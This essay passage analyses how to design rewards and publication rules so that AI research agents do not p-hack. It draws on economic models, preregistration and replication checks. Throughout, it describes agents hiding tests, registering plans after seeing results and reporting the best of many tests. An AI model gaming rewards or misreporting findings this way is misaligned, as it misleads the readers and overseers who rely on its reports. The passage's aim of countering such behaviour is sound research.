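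Economic theory supports matching rewards to the cost of manipulation. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, model a researcher who can shift a reported result at a cost that grows with the size of the shift. A journal wants to publish results that would change readers' decisions, but readers' attention is limited. If it publishes everything above a cutoff, researchers whose results fall just below will shift them to reach it. The best rule instead raises the cutoff and publishes results in a band below it with a probability that increases gradually toward the cutoff. Within the band, the added chance of publication from shifting a result is worth exactly what the shift costs.

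The band is wider when manipulation is easier. If the effort of shifting a result by one unit offsets half the value of a publication, the band is two units wide. If it offsets a twentieth, the band is 20 units wide. For an agent that can hide tests with almost no effort, the same logic implies that its score should hardly depend on its result. Jagadeesan and Viviano also found that the best rule tolerates some manipulation, because eliminating it would mean publishing too many unsurprising results.

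### Plans fixed in advance

An agent could also be required to name its main test before seeing the data. In Jagadeesan and Viviano's model, experiments with such plans are always preferable if they are cheap enough that researchers would still run them if journals published only the results that deserved attention. If experiments are expensive enough, accepting cheaper studies that authors might manipulate can be better, because a strict rule would leave too little research to publish. Much of an agent's work is cheap, which strengthens the case for plans. But a large increase in papers makes attention scarcer and publication less likely, so even a cheap study might stop being worthwhile for the agent's operator.

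A plan only helps if the agent cannot already know the result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration depends on the data not existing yet, and researchers cannot guarantee this when they can produce the data by querying a language model. An agent could run the study, find a positive result, and then register the plan that produces it. The solution in the paper's title is to commit to an analysis before the release of the model that will supply the data. For other studies, someone else could hold the data until the agent files its plan. The agent would also have to report on every plan. If it could register ten and publish one, its chance of a false positive would again be 40%.

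Fixed plans also make an agent less useful, because an unexpected pattern in the data may be worth pursuing. Gunsilius and colleagues designed their correction partly so that agents could keep exploring freely, but it treats the agent and its instructions as fixed. If an operator rewrites the instructions after seeing disappointing results, rerunning the agent will not reveal that selection.

### Scores that do not depend on the result

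Reviewers can also score a study before it has any results. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model writes a research plan, and a grader scores the plan against a list of criteria. The model's instructions forbid it to claim that it has done experiments or has results. This training doesn't reward the model for finding a positive result, but it also doesn't reward it for carrying out the study properly or reporting it accurately, so those would need separate checks.

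Jagadeesan and Viviano argue against basing publication on the design alone, because readers would spend their attention on results that don't affect their decisions. This objection is weaker for training an agent, because developers can reward it for a good plan and an accurate report without publishing the paper. A journal can decide later whether the result deserves readers' attention. The agent's operator could still withhold papers with null results.

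Jagadeesan and Viviano also consider a registry that gives researchers some credit for unsurprising results without taking up space in a journal. This could persuade people to run costly studies that might come out null. It would do less to stop an agent from searching, because the agent still gains by turning a null result into a positive one as long as a positive paper earns a higher reward than a registry entry.

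Another option is to reward a positive result only if it holds up on new data. In the ten-test example, the test the agent picked would have a 5% chance of giving a positive result again, so the average advantage of reporting the best of ten tests over reporting one fixed test would fall from 0.35 points to about 0.02. New data are easy to obtain for simulations and many machine learning experiments, but a clinical trial or survey would need new participants.
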